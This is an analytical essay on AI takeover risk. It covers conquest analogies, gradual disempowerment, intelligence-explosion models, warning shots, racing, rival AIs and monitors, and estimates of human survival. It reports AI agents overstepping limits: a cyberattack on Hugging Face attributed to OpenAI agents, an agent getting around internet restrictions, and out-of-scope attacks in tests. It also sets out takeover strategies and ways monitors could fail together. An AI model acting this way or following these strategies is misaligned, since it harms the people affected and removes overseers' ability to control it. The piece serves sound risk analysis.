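The Spanish had steel armour, horses and guns, but their enemies often managed to kill them. Kokotajlo, who stresses that he is not a historian, thinks that strategic and diplomatic skill gained in earlier conquests explains the rest of their success. He notes that the conquerors began with little knowledge of the places they invaded and spent much of the time fighting one another. He concludes that an AI might take over without godlike technology if it were about as superior to its opponents as these men were to theirs.

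Historians tell the story differently. According to Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán*, Spaniards made up less than 1 percent of the army that besieged the city. Most of the attackers were Nahuas, like the Aztecs themselves, and many were subjects of the empire. These allies made their own decisions, and when the defenders killed or captured about 80 Spaniards in June 1521, tens of thousands of them went home. They returned in large numbers only when the defenders were in retreat. The fall of the capital did not give Spain control of Mexico either, since campaigns in and around the former empire continued for another 26 years.

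NPR's *500 Years Later, The Spanish Conquest Of Mexico Is Still Being Debated* describes the work of the historian Matthew Restall, who calls Cortés a "mediocrity" with little personal influence on events. In his account, the main force was Tlaxcala, a rival of the Aztecs whose fighters outnumbered the Spanish 50 to 1. Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire* adds that the Tlaxcalans probably saw the Spanish as one more group that could help them achieve their own aims.

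Smallpox also weakened the defenders of Tenochtitlán, and a plague had struck the Inca empire before Pizarro met its emperor. Some critics think disease explains most of the Spanish success. Kokotajlo accepts that disease contributed, but points out that it killed Cortés's allies too. He also cites Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and without help from disease. But Afonso was trying to hold ports, which is much easier than ruling the empires behind them.

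Given these corrections, the conquests are poor evidence that a few hundred clever outsiders can defeat millions of people, but better evidence that a small group can end up in control after a war fought mostly by others. This is compatible with Kokotajlo's later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, which describes takeover as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey you, in which each victory brings more allies. He had already suggested in 2020 that an AI takeover might look like a conflict between two groups of humans, in which the group with AI advisers wins and ends up taking orders from them.

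An AI would lack some of the conquistadors' advantages. It would start on other people's computers, among people who have read many warnings about it, and it could not expect outside reinforcements. It might, however, understand human politics far better than Cortés understood Mexico. The conquests are also a poor basis for estimating how often such attempts succeed. Kokotajlo mentions perhaps half a dozen to a dozen other expeditions in the Americas that found little and starved, and says Cortés and Pizarro nearly met the same end.

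### Handing over control piece by piece

An AI might gain control without a war if people gave it power because it did the work better. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could lose control this way even if no AI system ever planned to take it.

One argument is that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have to give these people some of what they want. Voting and the law also matter, but they are easier to keep when a government cannot function without its citizens. If AI replaced people in all these roles, institutions could run well without them and would have less reason to serve them.

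AI could gain control through the economy, politics and culture together. Firms replace staff with AI because it is cheaper, then let it make business decisions because human managers are too slow. The state comes to depend on taxing AI companies instead of wages, and uses AI for administration and policing. AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, which gives governments and companies new ways to influence opinion and makes it harder for people to organise. Each change makes the next one easier, because people with less economic power have less political influence, and a government that needs them less has less reason to protect their jobs.

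Dependence on AI may also make the process hard to reverse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how, once AI sets the pace in an industry or an army, everyone needs more AI to keep up. People lose the skills to do the work themselves, and eventually no one can remove the systems without risking collapse, much as no country could now switch off its power grid. AI companies are already delegating some of their own work. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February, though the ratings were made by Anthropic's own models.

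*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a future to states that live on oil and need little of their citizens' labour, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. Its claim that most people in these countries live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the government has spent much of the oil money on its citizens. These two monarchies still illustrate the political half of the argument, because people can live comfortably under a government they have little power to change.

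One objection is that this process would take power from most humans but not all. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that states may neglect citizens whose labour they no longer need, but says it is hard to see how heads of state and of the top AI companies would lose power unless their AI systems were misaligned. If the systems do what their owners want, the owners remain in charge. Defenders of the argument reply that competition could pressure even the owners to defer to their AI, because an owner who often overruled it would lose business to one who did not. But an owner willing to accept that loss could still intervene. Without misalignment, then, rule by a few people seems more likely than rule by AI.

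Another objection is that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, so in their account society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that people would interpret what was happening, organise and resist, perhaps well before the technology was ready. This is a strong objection to treating the process as inevitable, but a weaker reason to expect a good outcome, since Jedlička himself thinks these reactions could cause major conflict, and a government in conflict may rely on AI more.

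*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes giving AI systems a legal form similar to a company's, expects ordinary politics to be enough to keep humans in control, because they will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But a right to vote gives people little control if the elected government can no longer change anything important. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. By that test, a city that lets AI run its buses is not permanently disempowered if it can still change the timetable or stop using the system.

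In a comment on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, Matthew Barnett questions whether peaceful disempowerment would be bad. The aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution, and few people regret it. This dispute is about values and doesn't affect whether disempowerment could happen.

Whether gradual disempowerment counts as an AI takeover, in the narrow sense, depends on how the AI systems gain power and what they do with it. If people knowingly hand over every decision and the systems keep to the terms, there is no takeover, even if humans end up permanently disempowered and nobody ever agreed to that combined result. If misaligned systems obtain the power by deceit, or refuse to return it when the terms say they must, it is a takeover, and probably an easy one. A gradual handover could greatly improve a misaligned system's chance of success by putting it in charge of things it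 would otherwise have to seize.

### What intelligence cannot do

All these routes assume that greater intelligence brings much greater power. Grace doubts this because she thinks humans owe their success less to individual intelligence than to knowledge they share and build up over generations. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. Even within one society, a brilliant individual adds little to what people achieve together. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, still took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of his century, worked on it.

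This is a good reason to doubt that one system slightly cleverer than a human could outdo all of humanity. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that millions of copies of a system that has absorbed most of what people have written could do so, since they would be more like a society than a single genius. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at drawing on shared knowledge and at coordinating.

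She also asks how much better than humans a superintelligence could be. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a competent child, and even a superintelligence probably could not forecast the weather much further ahead than we can. If politics and war are similarly unpredictable, a long, intricate plot would fail however clever the plotter was. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) apply this idea to two abilities that would matter in a takeover, predicting that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

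There is some evidence against the prediction about persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A gap that large should not have been possible if human experts were already near the limit of what persuasion can do. But giving to charity isn't necessarily against the donor's interests, so the study does not directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Persuading an official to betray her country would be much harder than persuading someone to donate, and people may also learn to distrust persuasive machines.

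Unpredictability may also hurt the AI less than it first seems to, because the AI can choose plans that work in many circumstances and change them when something goes wrong. Cortés, for example, did not expect a rival Spanish army to arrive, but he dealt with it and ended up stronger.

Another limit is that much of the work of gaining power is physical, such as running experiments, building factories and moving materials. If thinking took up 30 percent of a project's time, an AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need the other 70 percent. Even if thinking took up 90 percent, the project would go only ten times faster, however intelligent the AI was.

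According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be similarly delayed throughout the economy, because organisations need time to change how they work and are especially cautious where mistakes are dangerous.

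Research results in 2026 follow a similar pattern. Progress has been fast in mathematics, which requires little besides thinking. With *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from a single unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Open-ended research has gone less well. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The study covered only two cases, and the agents were far from superintelligent, but it suggests that research judgement is still harder for AI than carrying out the work.

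Delays in the physical world would slow a takeover but might not prevent it. An AI that was willing to wait could use existing factories or pay people to run its experiments. The delays would help humans mainly by giving them more time to notice and respond.

Attacks on computers involve much less waiting, because an agent can try something, see the result within seconds and try again. Software also now controls a great deal of money and machinery. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports on pre-release tests of OpenAI's current flagship model with its cyber safeguards switched off. Astra completed a simulated attack on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. These results and the real break-in at Hugging Face make cyberattack the area with the strongest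 evidence of dangerous ability. But breaking into an organisation's systems is far from controlling the organisation, because its staff can disconnect machines, restore backups and call the police.

That difference leads to what may be the best objection, that power rests mostly on institutions. Presidents, judges and bankers have power because other people accept their decisions. Grace observes that the cleverest people do not run the world, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major political force. AI systems currently have no votes or property. People have good reason not to trust them, and may prefer to give an important job to a human who uses AI as a tool. With such tools, a superintelligence's human opponents would also be much more capable than people are today.

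Grace adds that large corporations already pursue goals with abilities far beyond any individual's, yet they have not taken over. One reply is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or resign. A company staffed by copies of one AI might lack these checks. The small influence of clever people also tells us little about a superintelligence, because the gap between a Mensa member and an average person is tiny compared with the gap that defines superintelligence.

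The institutional objection is therefore strong against an AI that tries to take power from outside, but it depends on people staying in charge of the institutions. Cortés could not have ruled Tenochtitlán by giving its people orders directly, so he gave orders through their emperor. An AI could work through a general or a minister who trusted its advice. If people had already put AI in charge of payments, logistics and weapons, it might not need a human intermediary.

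## Whether people or other AIs would stop it in time

While people still run the institutions a dangerous AI depends on, its developer can retrain or delete it, a government can shut the data centers it runs on, and other companies can cut it off from their systems. But people have to recognise the danger and agree on a response before any system becomes able to take over. How long they have depends largely on how fast AI improves.

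### How fast AI could improve itself

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than anyone at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Each machine could then design a better one, and he concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. But the process could stall if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than the machines' ability to find them.

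A simple model makes this precise. Suppose that an AI's capability is the amount of research it can do in a day on fixed hardware. Let r be the number of times capability doubles when researchers double the total work they have put in so far. To double capability once, they must multiply that total by 2^(1/r), so each doubling of capability takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. If AI does all the research, it also works twice as fast after each doubling. Each doubling therefore takes

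2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes three months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 months |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 13 years |

Ten doublings make the AI about a thousand times as capable, so a fairly small difference in r determines whether people have months or years to adapt.

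Taken literally, the model also implies that at r = 1.2 infinitely many doublings would fit into 28 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this. An AI that improves AI has to design, train and test each successor, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. Capability can become infinite only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, however large each improvement is. He thinks that is very unlikely, because some steps need a minimum amount of time. He finds it plausible that progress will speed up as machines replace people in the process, continue at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off near some limit.

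Progress could still be dangerously fast without becoming infinite. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, every year would bring a decade's progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that AI's total capacity for intellectual work is growing more than 500 times faster than humanity's. Once AI can match human researchers, they expect it to bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. For progress in AI itself, MacAskill's best guess is three to five years' worth in the first year after AI takes over all AI research, though he gives a much larger explosion a probability of perhaps 10 to 20 percent.

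Thorstad is more sceptical, and *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists him among the critics who think that arguments for an intelligence explosion assume rapidly accelerating growth without enough support. The history of other technologies partly supports these critics. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that steady progress in industries from farming to computer chips has required ever more research effort. This shows that ideas get harder to find, but not that the difficulty would grow faster than AI researchers would improve, because the products of those industries did not do the research.

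### What the 2026 measurements suggest

Cunningham and colleagues put the nearest equivalent of r at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. Other estimates they list for leading models range from 2.5-fold to tenfold growth in efficiency a year. With the same growth in effort, r would be between about 0.8 and 2.1, so the past data do not show whether r is above or below 1.

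That figure describes what would happen if AI did all the research, but people still do much of it. To see how strong the feedback is now, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score. Their figures imply that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For AI progress to keep accelerating without extra people or hardware, those 4.5 points would have to double research productivity, which is about 15 percent per point.

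The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, after the company's models had gained roughly 16 points. That is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the benefit, so the true average may be lower still. But they also expect the benefit of each point to be increasing, so the current figure may be above the average. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to running its own coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months.

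Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research also suggests that the feedback is getting stronger, but the share of work that AI does doesn't measure how fast the research is going. Progress could slow down even with AI doing all the research, if the remaining ideas were hard enough to find. The AI might also have to wait for hardware. By one estimate, 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than training the models it released. And AI may improve only some parts of the research process, in which case the other parts would limit its overall speed.

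Cunningham and colleagues think any acceleration is likely to come first in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. An AI that improved this way might become superb at hacking but remain mediocre at strategy. It could do serious damage, but people would have more time before it could take over than they would expect from its progress in programming.

We can't confidently predict what will happen next from any of these measurements. Ord shows that returns over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because they may rise or fall later. He also shows that small differences near the borderline lead to very different futures. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times. A sharp fall in those would be useful evidence that people would soon have much less time to respond.

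### Whether there is only one chance

Yudkowsky and Soares write that "humanity only gets one shot at the real test" of controlling a superintelligence. In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of their book, Collier objects that this assumes a sudden jump from AI weaker than people to AI no one can resist. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, developers can learn from each system before building the next. She says the book barely mentions this jump and doesn't defend it. She also points out that AI has already spent years between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, a range Yudkowsky once predicted it would cross in almost no time.

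Yudkowsky told Collier that he does not think his arguments depend on a fast takeoff. He can still argue that, however gradual progress is, developers cannot test a system in the decisive situation before it arises.

There will always be a first real test, when a model could take over, but people can prepare for it better if progress is slow. If a company releases a new model every five months and each is slightly better than the last, the first model that could take over will closely resemble one that developers have already studied. At ten times the present pace, five months would bring about as much change as the period from 2019, when the best language models were barely coherent, to early 2023, when they answered questions fluently. Developers would then learn much less about the later model from testing the earlier one.

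Collier is therefore right that the claim that failure is nearly certain needs an argument about speed, whether the failure is takeover or extinction. But steady progress could create the danger without a sudden jump if it were several times faster than testing a system, understanding what went wrong and fixing it.

Governments may have even more trouble keeping up. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the history of the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that he and the others would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. AI advisers could help leaders think faster, but only if leaders had good reason to trust them.

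### Warning shots

A failed takeover attempt might persuade people to act in time. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a review of Carlsmith's report, Aschenbrenner (2021) describes a good outcome in which an AI causes a serious scare and people shut it down. Governments then halt work on similar systems while researchers use narrower, safer AI to solve the alignment problem.

In his replies to the review, Carlsmith agrees that weaker AI could help in this way, but doubts that the world would agree to halt such a profitable industry. The AI would have to be capable enough to frighten governments into halting it, but not capable enough to succeed in taking over, and he thinks few systems may fall between those levels. Faster progress would also leave less time to act. If AI would take two years to pass through that range at today's pace, it would take only five to eight months at the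 pace MacAskill expects.

Warning shots also give a biased picture of the danger, because they come from systems that are overconfident, impatient or about to lose their chance, not from those waiting to grow stronger. Developers might fix the faults that led to one failed attempt and conclude that the next model was safe when it was only more cautious.

People may also get used to the warnings. Aschenbrenner assumes that people would correct any attempt short of complete takeover. But Carlsmith thinks an AI might copy itself onto the internet and start making money there, and that people might tolerate this as one more problem among many. Similarly, computer crime does enormous damage every year, but no single case has persuaded governments to shut down the internet.

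### The checkpoints argument

Another reason for optimism is that an AI would need physical things that people can see. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema that any path to extinction by a rogue AI includes several points where people could intervene. AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs. If it killed them, it could keep running only if someone had already automated mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, which would take a long time and be hard to miss. Giving AI control of weapons of mass destruction would be another visible step. People also control the growth of AI's energy use, because they build the data centers.

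This argument is stronger against extinction than against takeover. An AI that needs human workers has a reason to keep them alive, but not to leave them in charge. Human rulers have also depended on the people they ruled, for example to grow their food. The AI could first take control of governments and companies, then order people to build the automated factories. By then, the people who could have stopped the work would no longer be free to do so.

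A checkpoint is also useful only if someone is willing to stop there. Each step towards automation brings profits or military advantages to whoever takes it, and no single step looks like the moment humans lose control. But people do sometimes refuse. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition can slow AI down even if residents aren't thinking about AI takeover, although a company that fails to build in one town can try another.

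Aschenbrenner thinks computing hardware would give people an advantage even late in the process. If a rogue AI began causing havoc, the US Navy could intercept shipments of chips, and missiles could destroy its data centers. Carlsmith replies that a dangerous system, once trained, might need only a small part of the world's hardware. It could hide there, or persuade people to protect it. Officials might also hesitate to bomb a data center that hospitals and banks relied on, especially if they were unsure the danger was real.

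### What companies and governments did in 2026

The Hugging Face attack was the closest thing to a warning shot so far, and it tested how quickly a developer would notice. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from July 11 to 13. On July 20, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Although a week is a short time for a criminal investigation, systems this fast can do a lot in that time.

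OpenAI then slowed down without any law requiring it to. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that for two weeks the company had paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until August 28. On September 1 it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the first of its models to receive that rating. Two days later it began to release the model and reserved the most dangerous abilities for a small group of testers.

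On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a much wider pause in training its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

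This record counts against the view that companies will ignore every warning until it is too late. OpenAI found problems in its own tests and gave up a valuable product because of them. But the company decided for itself when it was safe to continue, and a new incident followed within a month of the first restart. The failures were easy to recognise once someone looked, because the agents had written down much of what they were doing. The record is a poor guide to how a company would respond to a system that hid its intentions well, or to doubtful evidence against a product it badly needed to sell.

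The American government did less. On September 29 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The Associated Press described it in a headline as an agreement to "self-police" AI development. Trump had said a few days earlier that the country was not going to put on the brakes, and on the day of the signing he promised never to "stifle" AI.

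Governments can change course, however. Cunningham and colleagues note that the administration reacted to Anthropic's Mythos model despite having taken a hands-off approach earlier, and they take this as a reason to give more weight to political barriers. If a limited failure could prompt a reluctant government to act, a much worse one might prompt it to do more, but it would have to do so before a system existed that could resist.

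### Racing

A company or country that slows down may lose its lead to a rival that does not. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is understandable, since a pause by the most careful company could leave less careful ones in front. But if every company reasons this way, none will stop, even if all would prefer a general pause.

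The same problem is harder to solve between countries, because no government has the power to enforce an agreement between them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race between the United States and China would bring three dangers: the United States might lose, the race might lead to war, or both countries might lose control of the AI they build. They expect competition to weaken safety practices and the rules that govern them.

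An intelligence explosion would make this worse. A three-month lead amounts to three months of progress at today's pace, but two and a half years if research goes ten times as fast. The leader would therefore lose the most ground by pausing just when people most needed time to test new systems. The rival would also have more reason to fear falling behind, and might attack the leader's data centers or skip its own safety tests to catch up. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side may misjudge the size of the lead.

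Neither government, however, would gain by building an AI that overthrew it. If both thought that was likely, they would have a common interest in going slowly, and each would benefit from the other's safety research. A race is most dangerous when leaders think falling behind the other country is a greater risk than losing control of their own AI.

It is also unclear how much of a race there is. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, and warn that American policy could provoke it into trying. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could help them respond together to a warning shot, but it doesn't commit either side to slowing down.

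### Whether rival AIs would help

Other AIs might stop a takeover even if people are too slow. Aschenbrenner sees human society as a collection of badly behaved individuals, companies and states that keep one another in check. Amazon is very powerful and does not share all of humanity's goals, but laws and competitors restrain it. He expects the same to happen with AI. A misaligned system would appear when many other advanced systems already existed, including some that specialised in defending computers. People could tell these systems to fight it, and he finds it implausible that they would all fail in the same way at once.

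Carlsmith answers that AIs could keep one another in check without protecting people. Humans compete with each other, and no single human has taken over the world, but this has not given chimpanzees any power. He imagines several powerful AIs, each trying to get as many clicks as possible on a different website. They might be so evenly matched that none could defeat the others, while humans were too weak to compete with any of them.

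Rivalry between AI systems can protect people only if at least some of the powerful systems are on their side. Developers might manage this by building aligned systems that are as capable as the misaligned ones. But if the only known way of making a system safe also makes it much slower or more expensive, the safe systems may lose. People might instead try to use one misaligned system against another, but they would have to control the system they were using, and they would be tempted to give it more computing power and freedom so that it could win. Carlsmith thinks such methods would be at best a temporary fix. A temporary fix could still be valuable if people used the time to learn how to build aligned systems.

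How likely the systems are to fail together depends on why they are misaligned. If one developer made a careless mistake, its competitors' systems may be fine, but if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, everyone who builds one will probably build a misaligned one. American and Chinese military AIs could both be misaligned for this reason, even if their developers had never shared any code.

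Suppose a company uses five AI monitors, and each has a one in five chance of missing a plot. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000. But if there is also a 10 percent chance that a shared flaw makes them all miss it, the company has at least a 10 percent chance of missing the plot, however many monitors of this kind it adds.

Misaligned AIs would not automatically be allies, since an AI has no general reason to help another that has different goals. Carlsmith does not assume they would work together, and he thinks people should try to reward AIs that truthfully expose one another. The evidence from 2026 is not encouraging. As far as METR could tell, even the Hugging Face agents that stayed out of the attack never tried to alert a human. But nobody had offered them a reward for reporting the others, and systems from competing companies might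 behave differently.

Keeping the systems separate may become harder once AI does most AI research. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could then deliberately corrupt all its successors. If a company let one model train the next generation, test it and build the monitors that watched it, all these systems might serve the same hidden goal. An outside monitor that the model had no part in building would be a better safeguard, if it were capable enough to understand what it saw.

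## Whether humans would survive a takeover

If misaligned AI systems gained effectively all power over the world, humans might or might not still be alive a century later. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported that AI researchers had publicly acknowledged some chance of AI killing off humanity within a decade. The article listed losing control of AI as one of two broad ways this could happen.

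In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that if AIs take over, human extinction is about 25 percent likely and the expected death toll is about half of the people now alive. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, but he finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone.

### Three causes of death

AIs might kill people in order to win. Greenblatt thinks this could kill most of humanity or almost no one, depending partly on how strong the AIs are. A system that could take control in many ways can pick one that doesn't kill people. A weaker system might need to start a pandemic to have a good chance of winning, and might then kill more people to prevent a revolt. Failed attempts by earlier systems could also cause many deaths. But an AI that still needed human allies, as Cortés did, would have a reason to kill fewer people.

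The second cause is industrial growth, which would make the Earth unliveable. Greenblatt expects that this would kill everyone if the AIs had no reason at all to keep people alive.

AIs might also want to harm people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Humans feature heavily in AI training, so an AI could end up with desires about humans in particular. For example, it might want everyone to approve of it, and rewire their brains to make sure they do. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its desires would probably come to care about something less specific than the condition of the people alive now.

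### What it would cost to spare people

Greenblatt has doubts about extinction because the AIs would need so little reason to spare people. An AI that could spread to other galaxies would get nearly all its resources from outside the solar system. Keeping people alive would mainly delay that expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. During the delay, a few distant galaxies would move out of reach as the universe expands, but this process takes billions of years, and a month is only about one twelve-billionth of a billion years. Greenblatt concludes that the AIs would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually use.

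Preserving the Earth's environment would take more resources than keeping people alive in shelters, but he thinks it would probably still take less than a billionth of the available resources. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth.

A very slight concern for humans could therefore protect them from industrial growth, but it would not protect them if killing them helped the AI win. An AI that gave up a 1 percent better chance of victory to spare people would be sacrificing ten million times as much as if it gave up a billionth of its resources.

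Greenblatt also describes three situations in which an AI's slight concern for humans would not protect them even from industrial growth. The AI might be so impatient that it would lose more than a millionth of what it values by waiting a month, although an impatient AI would have less interest in taking over and more in accepting a deal. Several AIs might be racing each other for resources, so that any one of them would lose a large share by slowing down to protect people. Or the AI might never act on its concern. Human organisations are bad at pursuing tiny priorities that have little to do with their main work, and a superintelligence might have the same fault.

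### How the estimate is built

The table gives the main figures behind Greenblatt's estimate, all of which assume that a takeover has happened.

| Claim | Probability or share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive | 85% | Guess |
| A slight motive is not enough | 20%, or 15% after allowing for stronger motives | Guess |
| Industrial growth kills a large share of people | 25% | Calculated from the rows above, then adjusted |
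| Industrial growth kills everyone | 15% | Guess |
| An active wish to harm kills many people | 8% | Guess |
| An active wish to harm kills everyone | 4% | Guess |
| The takeover itself kills everyone, if industrial growth does not | 5% | Guess |
| Average share of people killed by the takeover itself, if industrial growth does not kill everyone | 25% | Guess |

Greenblatt estimates an 85 percent chance that the AIs have some motive to keep people alive and an 85 percent chance that this motive is enough, which gives about a 72 percent chance of both. He raises this to about 75 percent because some AIs may not want rapid industrial growth. That leaves about a 25 percent chance that industrial growth kills a large share of people.

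If the three causes are independent, the chance that humanity escapes extinction from all of them is

0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.78

So the probability of extinction is about 22 percent, which Greenblatt gives as about 25 percent. In the remaining 75 percent of cases, he estimates that 35 percent of people die on average. This adds 0.75 × 0.35, or about 26 percent, to the 25 percent from extinction, so the expected share of people who die is roughly half.

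The result depends most on the guess that 85 percent of these AIs would have some motive to keep people alive. One reader of the Redwood Research notes accepts the general reasoning but puts that figure at no more than 10 to 15 percent. If AIs without the motive nearly always kill everyone, as Greenblatt thinks, the lower figure raises the probability of extinction from about 25 percent to about 85 percent or more.

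### Why indifference would be fatal

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares defends Greenblatt's starting point that an AI with no concern for people would kill them. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". The AI could use the energy of both the Earth and the Sun, which is a reply to the common objection that it could leave us alone and go elsewhere because the Sun has far more. If it built a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, the Earth would freeze without the AI ever touching it.

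Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a serious rival to the first. He thinks it would be easier for the first to kill people than to watch them forever. He also doubts that people could stay alive by being useful. Horses lost most of their economic value when cars arrived, and their numbers fell sharply. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like them.

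In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky compares a superintelligence to a billionaire. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault can afford to give you $77, but he won't unless he wants to. Similarly, the size of the solar system gives an AI no reason to leave a gap for the Earth in its shell around the Sun.

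Yudkowsky doubts that a superintelligence would be easygoing and stop once it had enough energy, as some people hope. Companies want systems that keep working at hard problems, and he expects such systems to keep finding uses for more energy. If a company's AI settled for the output of one solar panel, he argues, the company would call it a failure and build another. Even an AI that preferred to avoid effort might build a hard-working one to do things for it.

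These arguments show that an AI will not spare people just because doing so would take few resources, but they do not show that the AI will be indifferent. Yudkowsky says he is refuting only the claim that people will be safe even if the AI does not care about them. He also points out that an AI that did care would need to set aside little energy for them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Greenblatt and Yudkowsky therefore agree about what an indifferent AI would do but disagree about how likely an AI is to be completely indifferent.

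### Whether an AI would care slightly

Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. The reader who disputed Greenblatt's 85 percent argues that if developers were good enough at alignment to give an AI real concern for people, it probably would not have taken over.

An AI that took over might still leave humans alive, because sparing them requires much less concern for them than holding back from a takeover. To hold back, an AI may have to value people's freedom more than nearly everything it could gain by ruling the world, whereas to leave them alive afterwards, it may only have to value their lives more than a billionth of its resources. A takeover is therefore strong evidence that the AI did not care enough about people's freedom to hold back, but much weaker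 evidence that it does not care enough about their lives to spare them.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop RLHF, argues in a comment on Soares's post that an AI would quite likely care slightly about humans in some way. Its preferences will probably be messy, and there are many ways for it to care a little about the civilisation that created it. Humans spend small amounts on protecting the environment and on honouring gods they doubt exist. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more than that on each of many causes. Christiano says he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that supports a confident prediction of complete indifference.

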